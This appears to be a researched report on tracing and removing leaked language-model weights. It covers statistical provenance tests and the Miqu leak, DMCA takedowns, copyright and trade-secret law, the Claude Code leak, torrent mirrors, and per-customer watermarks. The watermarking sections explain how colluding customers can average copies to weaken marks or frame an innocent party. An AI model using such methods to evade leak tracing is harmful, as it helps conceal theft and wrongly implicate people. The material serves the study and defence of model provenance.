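Gao and colleagues set their test's false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. Its median power to detect a watermark in the text or several kinds of lower-precision weights was 77.4 per cent, or about three times in four. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples.

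They then checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. If all 31 had been running Meta's weights unaltered, the test should have flagged only one or two. Each check cost less than a dollar.

But the test checks whether two models are the same, not whether one was derived from the other. A quantized copy can fail it, as can an unrelated model, so a failure doesn't show that a service is running an unrelated model.

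Anthropic and academic cryptographers published a different solution to the same problem on 2 November 2026. Their system for "provable inference", FlashProve, has a provider first commit to a model and then lets it prove that each answer came from that model, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported on the portal Sina, in *Anthropic亲手终结「套壳AI」！17秒扒下假模型头套，验身速度快5000倍* (2026), that a home computer could now expose a substituted model in 17 seconds.

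The provider publishes the commitment, a short code computed from the weights that does not reveal them. 新智元 reports that the provider's machine then produces a proof of about 19 MB for each request, and that the 17 seconds is how long the customer's computer takes to check it. The provider's machine has much more work to do, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

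FlashProve ties an answer to a set of weights, but it doesn't show where the weights came from. A company selling a stolen model under a new name could commit to the stolen weights and issue valid proofs. FlashProve also works only if the provider takes part, whereas Gao and colleagues' test needs only ordinary access.

### False accusations

A provenance test can start a lawsuit or get a model taken down, so its mistakes are serious. Precision depends on how many of the suspect models are actually derived from the original, so investigators can't predict a test's performance from precision alone. The false-positive rate, the share of unrelated models that a test wrongly flags, is easier to apply across situations.

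*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reports a test that found 87.8 per cent of related models at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Suppose an investigator applies it to 1,000 uploads, of which 10 descend from the stolen model. It will find about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of the flagged models will be false positives. If 500 of the uploads are descendants, it will find about 439 and wrongly flag only about 5. The test is therefore safer for checking a model already under suspicion than for searching the whole of Hugging Face.

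Stemma looks for mistakes that two models share on multiple-choice questions. The tester needs the source model's token scores, but only ordinary answers from the suspect model. The tester searches a large pool for questions that the source gets wrong confidently and consistently, even when the options are reordered, and on which few unrelated models choose the same wrong answer, then gives those questions to the suspect. In one demonstration with a Qwen model, a fine-tuned relative gave the source's answer to 39 of 40 selected questions, while an unrelated model did so for 10, about what guessing among four options would give. With 40 questions picked at random, the gap was much smaller, 32 against 21.

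The 87.8 per cent figure comes from 770 pairs of models, which included several kinds of changes to the weights. In another 1,260 pairs, the models differed in how they were deployed, such as in the prompt template or sampling settings. Stemma found 93.5 per cent of these at the same false-positive rate.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical guarantee. Its program returns a set of likely ancestors rather than a single parent. The program finds the candidate closest to the suspect model and checks whether it is closer than chance would explain. If so, the program adds that candidate to the set and repeats the check on the rest until no candidate stands out. At the usual setting, and given enough prompts, the set will contain all the true ancestors at least 95 per cent of the time.

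In a trial with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the program found both 96 per cent of the time. It named 2.1 models on average, including roughly one wrong model for every six tests. Its guarantee limits how often it misses a true ancestor, but not how often it names an unrelated model. None of the models in the benchmark had more than 3 billion parameters.

Most of these methods still work well after the changes hobbyists usually make. In Tong and colleagues' benchmark, SeedPrints scored a perfect 1.000 on quantized and merged models and 0.970 on fine-tuned ones. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used specially constructed prompts to recognise descendants of five base models. They tested 463 variants with further training and 230 quantized ones, and reported few misses and almost no false matches. Most of the variants they missed had lost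 much of their general ability.

The conference version of *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that good results after fine-tuning can give "a false sense of safety", because a model's descent is harder to detect when the later training is as extensive as pretraining. Mistral's retraining of Llama 2 may have been closer to this harder case, since Mensch called it pretraining.

### What the tests could have shown about Miqu

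In January 2024, a hobbyist could have shown that Miqu descended from Llama 2 by comparing their weights, which were both public. The test would have been to dequantize one of Miqu's large weight matrices and compute the cosine similarity between each row and the same row of the corresponding Llama 2 matrix. A laptop would have been enough, since each matrix takes less than half a gigabyte at 16 bits. Rounding to 5 bits should lower the similarity by only about 0.001. If Miqu had been a new model that merely shared Llama 2's dimensions, nearly all of the 28,672 similarities would have been close to zero.

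Zhu and colleagues later used their row-matching test to confirm that Miqu descended from Llama 2. Comparing Miqu with the largest Llama 2 gave the smallest p-value the software could represent. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. They used alpindale's copy of Miqu, whose attention tables had been in the wrong order, but the test uses a different table, so that fault would not have affected the result.

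Showing that the model descended from Llama 2 would not have settled the argument over the leak, because a hobbyist's imitation built on Llama 2 would have passed the same test.

Testing Miqu against Mistral's paid service would not have shown whether it was a leak or an imitation either, since an imitation would also have given similar answers. Nikolić and colleagues' method would have needed controls that were themselves trained on Mistral Medium's answers to tell the two apart, and no such models were known. Model Equality Testing would probably have reported a difference in either case, because Miqu was quantized. If Mistral Medium was a later checkpoint, that would also have caused a difference. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models trained on identical data produce distinguishable text even when only the starting weights or the order of the data differ.

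Mistral could have settled the matter with its own files. If Mistral had made the leaked file itself, a matching hash would have been enough. Otherwise, it could have subtracted Llama 2's weights from both the leaked model's weights and its own, then compared the differences. Cosine similarity between the full weights is misleading here because any two descendants of Llama 2 resemble each other. Suppose Mistral's training changed the row from the earlier example, (3, −1, 2), to (3, −1, 3), and a hobbyist's training changed it to (4, −1, 2). The new rows have a similarity of 0.95, but the changes, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), have a similarity of zero. In a leaked copy, the changes would match Mistral's almost exactly, apart from rounding.

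Mistral also had its training records. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests based on the order in which a developer's model was trained on its text. Models tend to have better recall of later training text than of earlier text, so if a suspect model's recall of the documents follows the order of the developer's training run, it is unlikely to be independent of the developer's model. A hobbyist who had only collected answers from Mistral's model could not have reproduced that pattern. The tests are expensive, and outsiders couldn't have run them because Mistral hadn't published its training data.

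The early customers could have compared the weights too, since they had received copies from Mistral. Everyone else had to rely on Mensch's word.

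## Removing leaked copies: takedown notices, law and mirrors

A developer who can show that a leaked model is its own still has to get the copies removed, usually with a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. A notice works only against someone who hosts the files. It also depends on the developer holding a copyright in them, which is doubtful for model weights.

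### How a takedown notice works

A website that hosts users' files could be liable when a user uploads someone else's work. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* puts the damages for a single claim at up to $150,000. The DMCA's safe harbour protects the site from this liability if it removes the material after a proper complaint. The site therefore has a strong reason to act on a complaint and little reason to check whether it is justified.

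On GitHub, the procedure has four steps:

1. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the original work and the address of the copy. The sender states, under penalty of perjury, that they are acting for the owner.
2. GitHub publishes the notice without personal details and tells the user. If the complaint covers a whole repository, GitHub disables it promptly. If it covers only some files, the user gets about one business day to change or delete them.
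3. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, which GitHub also publishes and forwards to the owner.
4. The owner then has 10 to 14 days to file a lawsuit and send GitHub a copy. Otherwise GitHub puts the material back.

GitHub checks little more than whether each takedown notice or counter notice meets the formal requirements. It leaves the merits to the two parties and, if they can't agree, to a court.

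The third step is hard for hobbyists because a counter-notice must include the user's real name and address, a statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and consent to be sued in a US federal court. An anonymous uploader such as miqudev would have had to reveal their identity to Mistral to contest a notice.

GitHub doesn't normally disable forks along with the original repository, because their owners may have changed them. But if a network has more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of them if the sender of the takedown notice states that, based on a representative number of forks, all or most infringe.

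### Meta's notices over LLaMA

Meta used this exception against llama-dl, Shawn Presser's download script. OpSec Online sent the notice for Meta and copied GitHub's sentence about forks word for word, so one complaint reached 403 repositories. Presser's repository contained a script, not weights, but the notice covered "facilitating the downloading and/or streaming of content" as well as hosting it. The mention of streaming suggests a standard form written for films or music.

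Some hobbyists wanted to contest the takedowns. A draft counter-notice dated 31 March 2023, with the sender's name and address left blank, argued that LLaMA wasn't copyrightable because it was a functional product of mathematics, trained on public data. It is unclear whether anyone sent a counter-notice for llama-dl. If someone had, Meta would have had to let the script return or sue within two weeks, which would have meant going to court to defend its copyright in the weights.

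Meta is not known to have sued anyone over LLaMA's weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, write that the company eventually "gave up" as the model spread and people began contesting the notices. This may be right, but they cite only the llama-dl notice, which can't show what happened afterwards.

A lawsuit would also have been awkward for Meta because, like its competitors, it trained its models on other people's writing and needed courts to take a narrow view of what copyright forbids. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* summarises a Business Insider report that the company had used copyright to protect its model while arguing against others' copyright claims.

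Meta has continued to send legal letters, and by May 2026 a firm representing it had written to Heretic, a free-software project whose program stops language models from refusing requests. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that the project took down all its derivatives of Llama. Meta had released the Llama models itself, so the dispute was about what its licence allowed, and no court considered it.

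Compliance with a takedown letter is weak evidence that its legal claim is valid. A Dutch developer named Rijgersberg withdrew his language model, GEITje, after the anti-piracy group BREIN objected to its training data. Copyright experts had told him that the law was less clear than rights holders claimed, but he couldn't afford a long lawsuit over a hobby project. People who build on leaked weights usually can't afford one either.

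### Whether anyone owns copyright in weights

Henderson and Lemley think that weights are probably not copyrightable in the US. One of their two main reasons is that copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office looks for a person who had "creative control" over the work. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the training method, but the training program sets the billions of individual weights automatically.

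Their second reason is that copyright doesn't protect a procedure or method of operation, however someone writes it down. Weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns a prompt into an answer. A developer could claim copyright in the program that runs the model, because people wrote it, but this would be of little use against a leak. Hobbyists ran LLaMA with llama.cpp instead of Meta's program.

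The best argument that copyright protects model weights comes from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler automatically translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. A US appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying object code is infringement, even though hardly anyone can read it. Someone who downloads a leaked model also makes an exact copy of an expensive file that a machine produced under human direction.

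Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a person wrote, whereas weights are not. This seems to answer the objection for a model trained on most of the web, but it is less convincing when people have carefully selected the training material. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters amounts to authorship of the weights. It adds that small datasets for specialised training are more likely to qualify for protection as collections. A hobbyist who picked a few thousand examples by hand might therefore have a better claim to the changes in a fine-tune than Meta has to the base model.

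The same paper discusses the idea that weights are a compressed version of the training data. If a court accepted this, the weights could be a derivative work, but the rights would belong to the writers and artists whose work was in the data. AI companies are reluctant to make this argument because their opponents use it against them in court.

Recent decisions bear on whether model weights can be copyrighted but don't settle it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). The ruling excludes copyright in fully autonomous work, but a developer would argue that its engineers directed the training.

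The UK High Court dismissed a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. According to IP Defender's *UK Court Rules AI Model Weights Not Infringing Copies*, the court found that the model's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. This finding counts against the compression theory, but the court was deciding whether the weights infringed someone else's copyright, not whether Stability owned a copyright in them.

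UK law could still suit a developer better than US law, because it protects some computer-generated works that have no human author and gives the rights to whoever made the arrangements for creating them. But a developer would first have to persuade a court that a table of numbers is a literary work, which The Leaflet's *The heart of AI is not the code, it is the weights* considers difficult. In March 2026 the government proposed abolishing this protection, though AIMultiple's *Generative AI Copyright* notes that it remains in force unless Parliament changes the law.

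The European Union has a separate right for databases, which rewards investment and doesn't require creativity. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases* (2024) asks whether it could cover weights. One serious obstacle is that EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that a user can look up individually, and a single weight means nothing by itself. Another is that the EU's highest court has held that money spent on creating data, rather than collecting it, doesn't count. If the right did apply, it would favour European companies, so Mistral could try to use it but Meta probably couldn't.

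Most lawyers who have written on the subject doubt that copyright covers model weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) calls weights "unlikely to be copyrightable" because they are produced by training rather than by a human author. No court is known to have ruled on a developer's claim to own its weights. Until one does, developers can keep sending takedown notices, and most hosts will keep acting on them.

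### What publication does to a trade secret

Trade-secret law can protect information that has no author. In the US, information qualifies if it is valuable because others don't have it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights on a company's private servers fit this description well. But the protection lasts only as long as the secrecy, so it ends once the weights spread through a popular torrent.

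US courts have dealt with a similar leak. In 1999 people began posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The film industry's licensing body argued that DeCSS contained a stolen secret and sued Andrew Bunner, one of many people who had reposted it. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order barring him from posting the program, because it had spread so widely that there was probably no secret left. The court added that a brief or obscure posting doesn't necessarily destroy a secret. A company that finds its weights on an unknown page and gets them removed within an hour might therefore keep its trade secret protection, but Meta could hardly have kept it once thousands of people had LLaMA.

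The developer can still sue the intruder or employee who took the files, even after they have been published. It can also sue a competitor who received them privately before the leak and knew, or should have known, that someone had taken them improperly. Someone who downloads them from a public torrent months later is much safer from a lawsuit, because the files are no longer secret by then.

Mistral would have had a good claim against whoever leaked Miqu. But Mensch had said that the company had distributed the model "quite openly", and a defendant could have quoted him to argue that Mistral hadn't taken reasonable steps to protect the files. Meta would have faced a similar argument about LLaMA, since it had sent the weights to many outside researchers.

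The hobbyists' argument over whether Miqu was a leak or an imitation also mattered legally. Henderson and Lemley note that trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, which means working out a secret by studying a lawfully obtained product. The employee who leaked the actual files could not use this defence. An outsider who trained Llama 2 on Mistral Medium's answers could have tried it, though Mistral might still have accused them of breaking its terms of service.

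### Why a contract stops with the customer

A developer can use a contract to forbid things that copyright doesn't cover, but the contract binds only people who agree to it. As Henderson and Lemley write, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Meta's approved researchers had accepted a licence that banned commercial use, and Mistral's early customers had presumably accepted some terms too. Someone who took LLaMA from a torrent, or Miqu from miqudev's page, had made no agreement with either company.

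Even a contract claim against someone who agreed to the terms can fail in the US, because federal copyright law overrides some claims that are too similar to copyright claims. Genius, a lyrics website, tried to use its terms of service to stop Google from copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and a federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim in 2022. Other US courts follow a 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, under which copyright law overrides almost no agreements.

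In a 2024 case over data taken from X, formerly Twitter, Judge William Alsup rejected terms that the company had imposed on hundreds of millions of users. He contrasted them with an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A confidentiality agreement that Mistral negotiated with a business customer would be much closer to such a contract, so a court would probably be more willing to enforce it than a public licence like Llama's.

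The customer is the most realistic target for a claim over a leak like Miqu's. An employee could rarely pay for the loss of a valuable model, but a business might be able to. The developer still has to prove which customer's copy leaked.

### The Claude Code takedowns of 2026

The largest recent test of takedown notices involved source code, not weights. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine release. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the archive held nearly 2,000 files. Copies spread quickly, and the file Jenkins describes was only 59.8 MB, less than 1/400 the size of the smallest Miqu file.

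Anthropic's complaint led GitHub to disable about 8,100 repositories. Some reports, including heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, give this as the number of takedown requests, apparently by mistake. Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* describes a notice against one repository and nearly 100 forks, along with a claim that many more forks infringed. GitHub then disabled the whole network of forks, as it had with the copies of Presser's script.

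This time, many of the disabled repositories in the network were lawful forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository and contained none of the leaked code. Within hours Anthropic reduced its request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest. By Anthropic's revised count, nearly 99 per cent of the removals had been unnecessary. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the removals were "not intentional", and a colleague blamed "a communication mistake".

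Anthropic's complaint alone affected about a sixth as many repositories as all the takedown notices GitHub processed in 2025. According to Jenkins, those 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 each.

The code remained available in other forms. Corsummit, citing the news site Decrypt, reports that copies appeared on decentralised code-sharing services within minutes of the takedowns. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the tool's core in another programming language overnight. The result, Claw-Code, received 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still available there at the end of April. Slashdot quotes a report that a programmer behind one such rewrite wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown.

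Courts have not tested whether a rewrite like this infringes Anthropic's copyright. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code may count as a derivative work, but questions how much copyright Anthropic has in the original, since Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90 per cent of its own code.

Leaked weights would be harder to replace than leaked source code, which a programmer can read and rewrite in another language. Nobody can write a fresh version of a model by reading its weights. The nearest equivalent is distillation, which requires a new round of training and usually produces a weaker model. Converting or quantizing the files changes the numbers slightly, but the result is plainly still a copy.

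### Torrents, private copies and derivatives

A takedown notice can get a website to delete its link to a torrent, but it can't remove the copies that people are sharing. Anyone who joins the torrent can see the internet addresses of the other participants, and film companies have used such addresses to identify people and sue them. A model developer could try the same, but it would need a copyright to sue over, and stopping one participant would leave the file available from the rest.

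Private copies are harder to remove because the developer can't tell who has them. Anyone with a copy can upload the files again after a takedown.

Derivatives are also difficult to remove because each has its own name and address. In April 2025 Hugging Face listed 88 adapters, fine-tunes and merges of a single copy of Miqu, and Mistral would have had to identify every one it wanted removed. It could have shown the origin of an ordinary fine-tune by comparing weights, but a merge of several earlier merges might contain only a small share of the original. An adapter contains none of the original weights, so its maker could argue that there was nothing of Mistral's to remove.

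### Pirate Face

Some people now prepare for removals. Pirate Face, a torrent index active in 2026, mirrors openly licensed models from Hugging Face. Its *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises links that "can never be taken down" and a system with no single owner or point of failure. It counts more than 669,000 eligible models.

The site is less open to leaked models than its name suggests. Its trending list includes only models under the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, and users can submit only models already on Hugging Face. It is better suited to models like WizardLM-2 and Mage-Flow, which Microsoft released under such licences and then withdrew. But uploaders choose their own licence labels, and at least one merge containing Miqu is labelled Apache 2.0, so a leaked model could probably be added too.

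The promise that models will stay available also depends on volunteers. A torrent needs seeders, computers that hold a complete copy and share it. Eight of the trending models on Pirate Face's front page had seeder counts, ranging from one to nine. An illustration on the same page, by contrast, shows a removed model with 1,240 people sharing it. The low counts hardly matter for now, because the torrents can also draw on Hugging Face's servers. But a 765 GB DeepSeek model had a single seeder. If Hugging Face removed it and that volunteer switched off their computer, nobody could download the model.

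Pirate Face's most useful feature may be that it publishes the hash Hugging Face recorded for each file, so someone who later finds a copy can check it against the version that used to be on the site. SceneWorks and M-vdBerg had no such independent record when they republished Microsoft's withdrawn models.

### Hugging Face's part in removals

Hugging Face has more influence over leaked weights than any other site. Its rules forbid uploads that infringe other people's rights, but users don't have to prove ownership before they publish a file. The site mostly waits for the developer to complain, and it left Miqu online when only users had objected.

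The site's staff have been firmer about malware than about leaks. After the November 2026 scan, they disabled the five models with malicious chat templates without any dispute over ownership. The difference is reasonable, because a security team can establish what a malicious script does, while a host usually can't tell whether an uploader had a company's permission. But a leaked model can therefore stay online indefinitely if its developer says nothing.

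Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) quotes chief executive Jensen Huang's promise that the site "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". The US Justice Department has been asking whether the $12.9 billion purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*.

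Nvidia hasn't announced any change to how the site handles leaks, and its interests conflict. It sells chips to people who run open models, so it benefits from a large and lightly policed collection. But it has also invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, and would be an attractive defendant for anyone seeking damages. If someone uploaded a supposed Anthropic checkpoint like Numbat, Nvidia's site would be hosting files allegedly stolen from a company Nvidia has invested in.

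### What removal still achieves

Removing a model from its main host makes it less convenient to get. A torrent user has to find a trustworthy link, wait for volunteers to send the files, and often convert them. Most people choose the easier source when they have one. A popular language tool on Pirate Face's list had a download count of 252 million but only seven seeders. That comparison exaggerates the effect of convenience, because nobody needs the torrent while the original is available, and no study has measured how far the use of a leaked model falls after a takedown. Many casual users would probably give up or choose a model they could get legally, but determined users, including those most likely to misuse a model, would not.

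The effect on businesses is probably greater. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, advises them to check that a model's licence permits their plans before they modify it or build products on it. A leaked model has no valid licence, so a cautious company would avoid it anyway. Smaller services are more willing to take the risk, and several have offered Miqu's derivatives to customers. They would be easy to find and would have something to lose. The safe harbour might not protect them, because it covers files that users store on a site, not models that a company chooses to run and sell. A letter from Mistral would probably have ended most of this trade, even though it couldn't have recalled private copies.

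A prompt notice also prevents its recipient from plausibly claiming to have thought the release was official, which matters if the developer later has to prove that the recipient knew the files were stolen. It is also evidence that the developer tried to protect its secret. Mistral gave up some of this advantage when Mensch asked for attribution and left the files online. A company selling access to Midnight-Miqu could cite that to argue that Mistral had accepted the leak. No one could argue the same about Meta, given its response to the LLaMA torrent.

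## Tracing a leak to the customer who held the copy

A developer that wants to sue a customer over a leak has to show whose copy got out. It can't do that from the weights alone if every customer received the same file. Meta seems to have sent researchers identical copies of LLaMA, since an engineer found that the torrent matched an official copy. Only the download link left beside the weights pointed to a particular applicant. A developer can prepare for a leak by slightly changing some weights in each customer's copy and recording who received which version.

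### What different watermarks identify

Many watermarks are identical in every copy of a model. Finding one in a leaked file proves who made the model, but proof of ownership "does not identify which client leaked it" (*Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, 2025).

A text watermark is a pattern in what a model writes, such as a slight preference for a secret list of words. Companies usually add it in the program that picks each token, so the mark disappears when someone runs copied weights with a different program. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a model trained to have this preference in its weights, which lets a developer recognise the model's text without access to the machine that produced it. But the mark identifies the model rather than the customer, and it passed to new models trained on the marked model's answers. Such a mark could not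 have settled whether Miqu was a leak or an imitation, because either would have had it.

A per-customer watermark is different in every copy. Researchers often call it a "fingerprint", although the developer adds it on purpose. *DeepMarks* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2018) proposed putting a separate code for each user into a network's weights.

### A secret pattern of small changes

One simple scheme starts with *n* weights chosen from the model. For each customer, a program draws a secret list of *n* random plus or minus signs, one for each weight. It adds a small amount, *e*, to each weight with a plus and subtracts *e* from each weight with a minus. If *e* is 0.001, a weight of 0.0312 becomes 0.0322 in one customer's copy and may become 0.0302 in another's.

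When a file leaks, the developer calculates a score for every customer on the list:

score = (sign₁ × weight₁ + sign₂ × weight₂ + …) ÷ (*s* × √*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the weights, which measures how widely they spread around their average of nearly zero. If a customer's copy didn't leak, that customer's signs are unrelated to the weights in the file, so the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Dividing the remaining sum by *s* × √*n* gives it a standard deviation of 1.

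For the customer whose copy did leak, the marks all add up. A plus sign meets a weight that the program raised, a minus sign meets one that it lowered, and each contributes *e* to the total:

expected score = *n* × *e* ÷ (*s* × √*n*) = *e* × √*n* ÷ *s*

If *e* is 0.05*s* and *n* is 1,000,000, the expected score is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 standard deviations. An innocent customer would score above 6 about one time in a billion. A developer with 1,000 customers could treat any score above 6 as a match, with about a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly accusing anyone.

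A million weights are a tiny part of a model the size of Miqu. The developer can also make each change smaller by marking more weights. With 100 million marked weights, *e* could be 0.005*s* and the score would still be 50.

*TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022) adapts a version of this method from third-generation mobile phones. Those phones transmitted at the same time on the same frequency, each with its own code, and the base station picked out one phone by correlating the combined signal with that phone's code. The detector in *TATTOOED* first subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones. This removes the main source of noise in the simple score and makes the mark much easier to find.

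### What rounding and further training do to the score

Quantization can erase many of these small changes. Suppose a 5-bit format spaces its 32 values evenly from −3*s* to 3*s*. The values are 0.19*s* apart, nearly four times the size of the mark, so most marked weights round to the same value as they would without the mark.

The mark survives in the average. Raising a weight by 0.05*s* gives it about a one-in-four chance of crossing into the next step, and a weight that crosses moves by the full 0.19*s*. Over a million weights, the average change is still 0.05*s*. Rounding does add some noise, with a standard deviation of 0.19*s* ÷ √12, or about 0.056*s*, but this barely increases the total spread:

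√(1² + 0.056²) ≈ 1.0016

The expected score falls from 50 to 49.9 with 5 bits, and would fall to about 48.5 with 3 bits. If the developer subtracts the original weights first, the 5-bit score is around 670.

Further training has a similar effect if its changes are unrelated to the secret pattern. The expected score is then roughly 50 times the cosine similarity between the weights before and after training. Vicuna 1.5's similarity to Llama 2 was 0.9985, so a mark in Llama 2 would still have scored 49.9 in Vicuna. In Code Llama, which was retrained more heavily, it would have scored about 34. Merging a marked model equally with an unmarked close relative halves the mark, for a score of about 25.

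These calculations assume an ideal case, in which the developer has the suspect weights themselves and knows which weight is which. If someone has shuffled the rows of a table, the developer must first match them to the original rows, as Pagnotta and colleagues do with cosine similarity.

### Customers who combine their copies

Customers can weaken the marks by averaging their copies. The original weights are the same in every copy, so averaging leaves them alone, but each customer's mark shrinks. With five copies, each mark is a fifth of its former size:

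expected score = 50 ÷ 5 = 10

All five customers would still score well above 6. With 25 copies, the expected score is only 2, too low to accuse anyone. Subtracting the original weights would raise the expected score to about 35, even after 5-bit rounding.

This simple scheme resists averaging well because it has a million signs to compare, but many published methods have room for only a short label. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing methods may not have enough room for the codes that trace colluders.

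Such a code gives each customer a string of symbols, each of which the developer marks separately. Suppose two colluders have the codes 3102 and 3121. In the average of their copies, the first two symbols, which both copies share, are still 3 and 1. The third is a mixture of 0 and 2, and the last is a mixture of 2 and 1. With four possible symbols in each position, there are 256 codes, and only four of them fit this result. If the codes were 16 symbols long, two colluders with random codes would typically agree in four places and differ in 12, and about one code in a million would fit.

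As more customers collude, more symbols appear in each mixture and more innocent customers match it. Tardos codes, which were designed for this problem, make some symbols common and others rare, with different odds in each position. Colluders can't average away a symbol they all have in the same position, and a rare symbol in the mixture is strong evidence against the few customers who have it.

Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, used Tardos-style codes in five open models and averaged groups of marked copies. The table gives the largest groups in which they identified every member in every trial:

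| Code | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 symbols, 16 positions | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 symbols, 32 positions | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 16 symbols, 12 positions | 64 | 50 | 20 |

Their method names nobody when the evidence is ambiguous, which is the right choice for evidence that might end up in court.

Other researchers give each copy its own set of secret prompts and answers. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) reports almost perfect detection of groups of three when the developer has more than 2,048 such pairs to distribute.

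Fei and colleagues try to make the averaged model useless. In each customer's copy of an image generator, they reorder and rescale some of the numbers and flip some of their signs. These changes cancel out when a copy runs on its own, but the numbers in two copies no longer correspond, so averaging them damages the model. A standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures (lower is better) rose from 23 to 79.

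Colluders might also try to frame someone outside their group. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) describes how they can mix marked recordings in unequal proportions so that the result points to a person they choose. They need their own labels and the victim's to calculate the proportions, so a developer has good reason to keep every customer's pattern secret.

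### How well the marks survived in tests

In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) marked models with 2 to 8 billion parameters by changing selected rows of the embedding table. The new values make a calculation come out close to zero when it is done with a secret key, which is different for each customer. The calculation uses a combination of weights that stays the same under several kinds of rearrangement.

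Liu and colleagues trained small adapters for mixture-of-experts models of 7 to 31 billion parameters, one adapter for every symbol in every position of the code. Each adapter makes the model use a particular expert when a prompt starts with a secret phrase. Training all 64 adapters took one to two hours on a single graphics card for the two models they timed. Making a copy for a new customer then took a few seconds, because the developer only had to add the 16 adapters that matched the customer's code to the weights.

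| Test | Guo and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | 100% detected, except 84% for the smallest model | 100% of symbols read from the weights |
| Pruning | Nearly 100% detected with 10% of weights set to zero | 100% read from the weights, but 69–77% from the choice of experts, with 25% of experts removed |
| Fine-tuning | 99–99.96% detected, by calculation | At least 98% of symbols read after 300 steps |
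| Averaging copies | Up to 8 users detected, at the best setting | See the previous table |
| Effect on quality | Average benchmark score changed by 0.5 points or less | Average accuracy fell by about 3% |

The fine-tuning results are less conclusive than they look. Guo and colleagues measured how many marked rows stood out after training, then calculated the detection rate by assuming the rows behaved independently. Liu and colleagues trained for only 300 steps with two examples in each, far less training than many hobbyists would do.

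The loss of quality was uneven, though Liu and colleagues call it negligible. One model's score on a coding test fell from 55.8 to 49.9, and another model's score on a reading test fell from 45.7 to 38.3. Some scores rose, so part of the variation is probably noise. Still, a customer paying for a coding model might notice a six-point drop.

Liu and colleagues' method can also identify a copy that someone is running as an online service. Using only the copy's text responses to 128 prompts, they recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 tests. The correlation scheme can't do this because it needs access to the weights.

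Marks that identify only the developer can also be durable. In *PathMark*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) could still read about 90 per cent of their mark after pruning 25 per cent of the model. Pagnotta and colleagues could still read their whole mark in a small image classifier with three-quarters of its weights set to zero, when the classifier was only guessing.

Text watermarks fade faster. Te Lintelo and colleagues detected theirs in 92.5 per cent of marked texts on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the detection rate fell to between 60 and 66 per cent. The mark lowered benchmark accuracy by only 0.4 per cent on average, but it worsened perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by 14 per cent.

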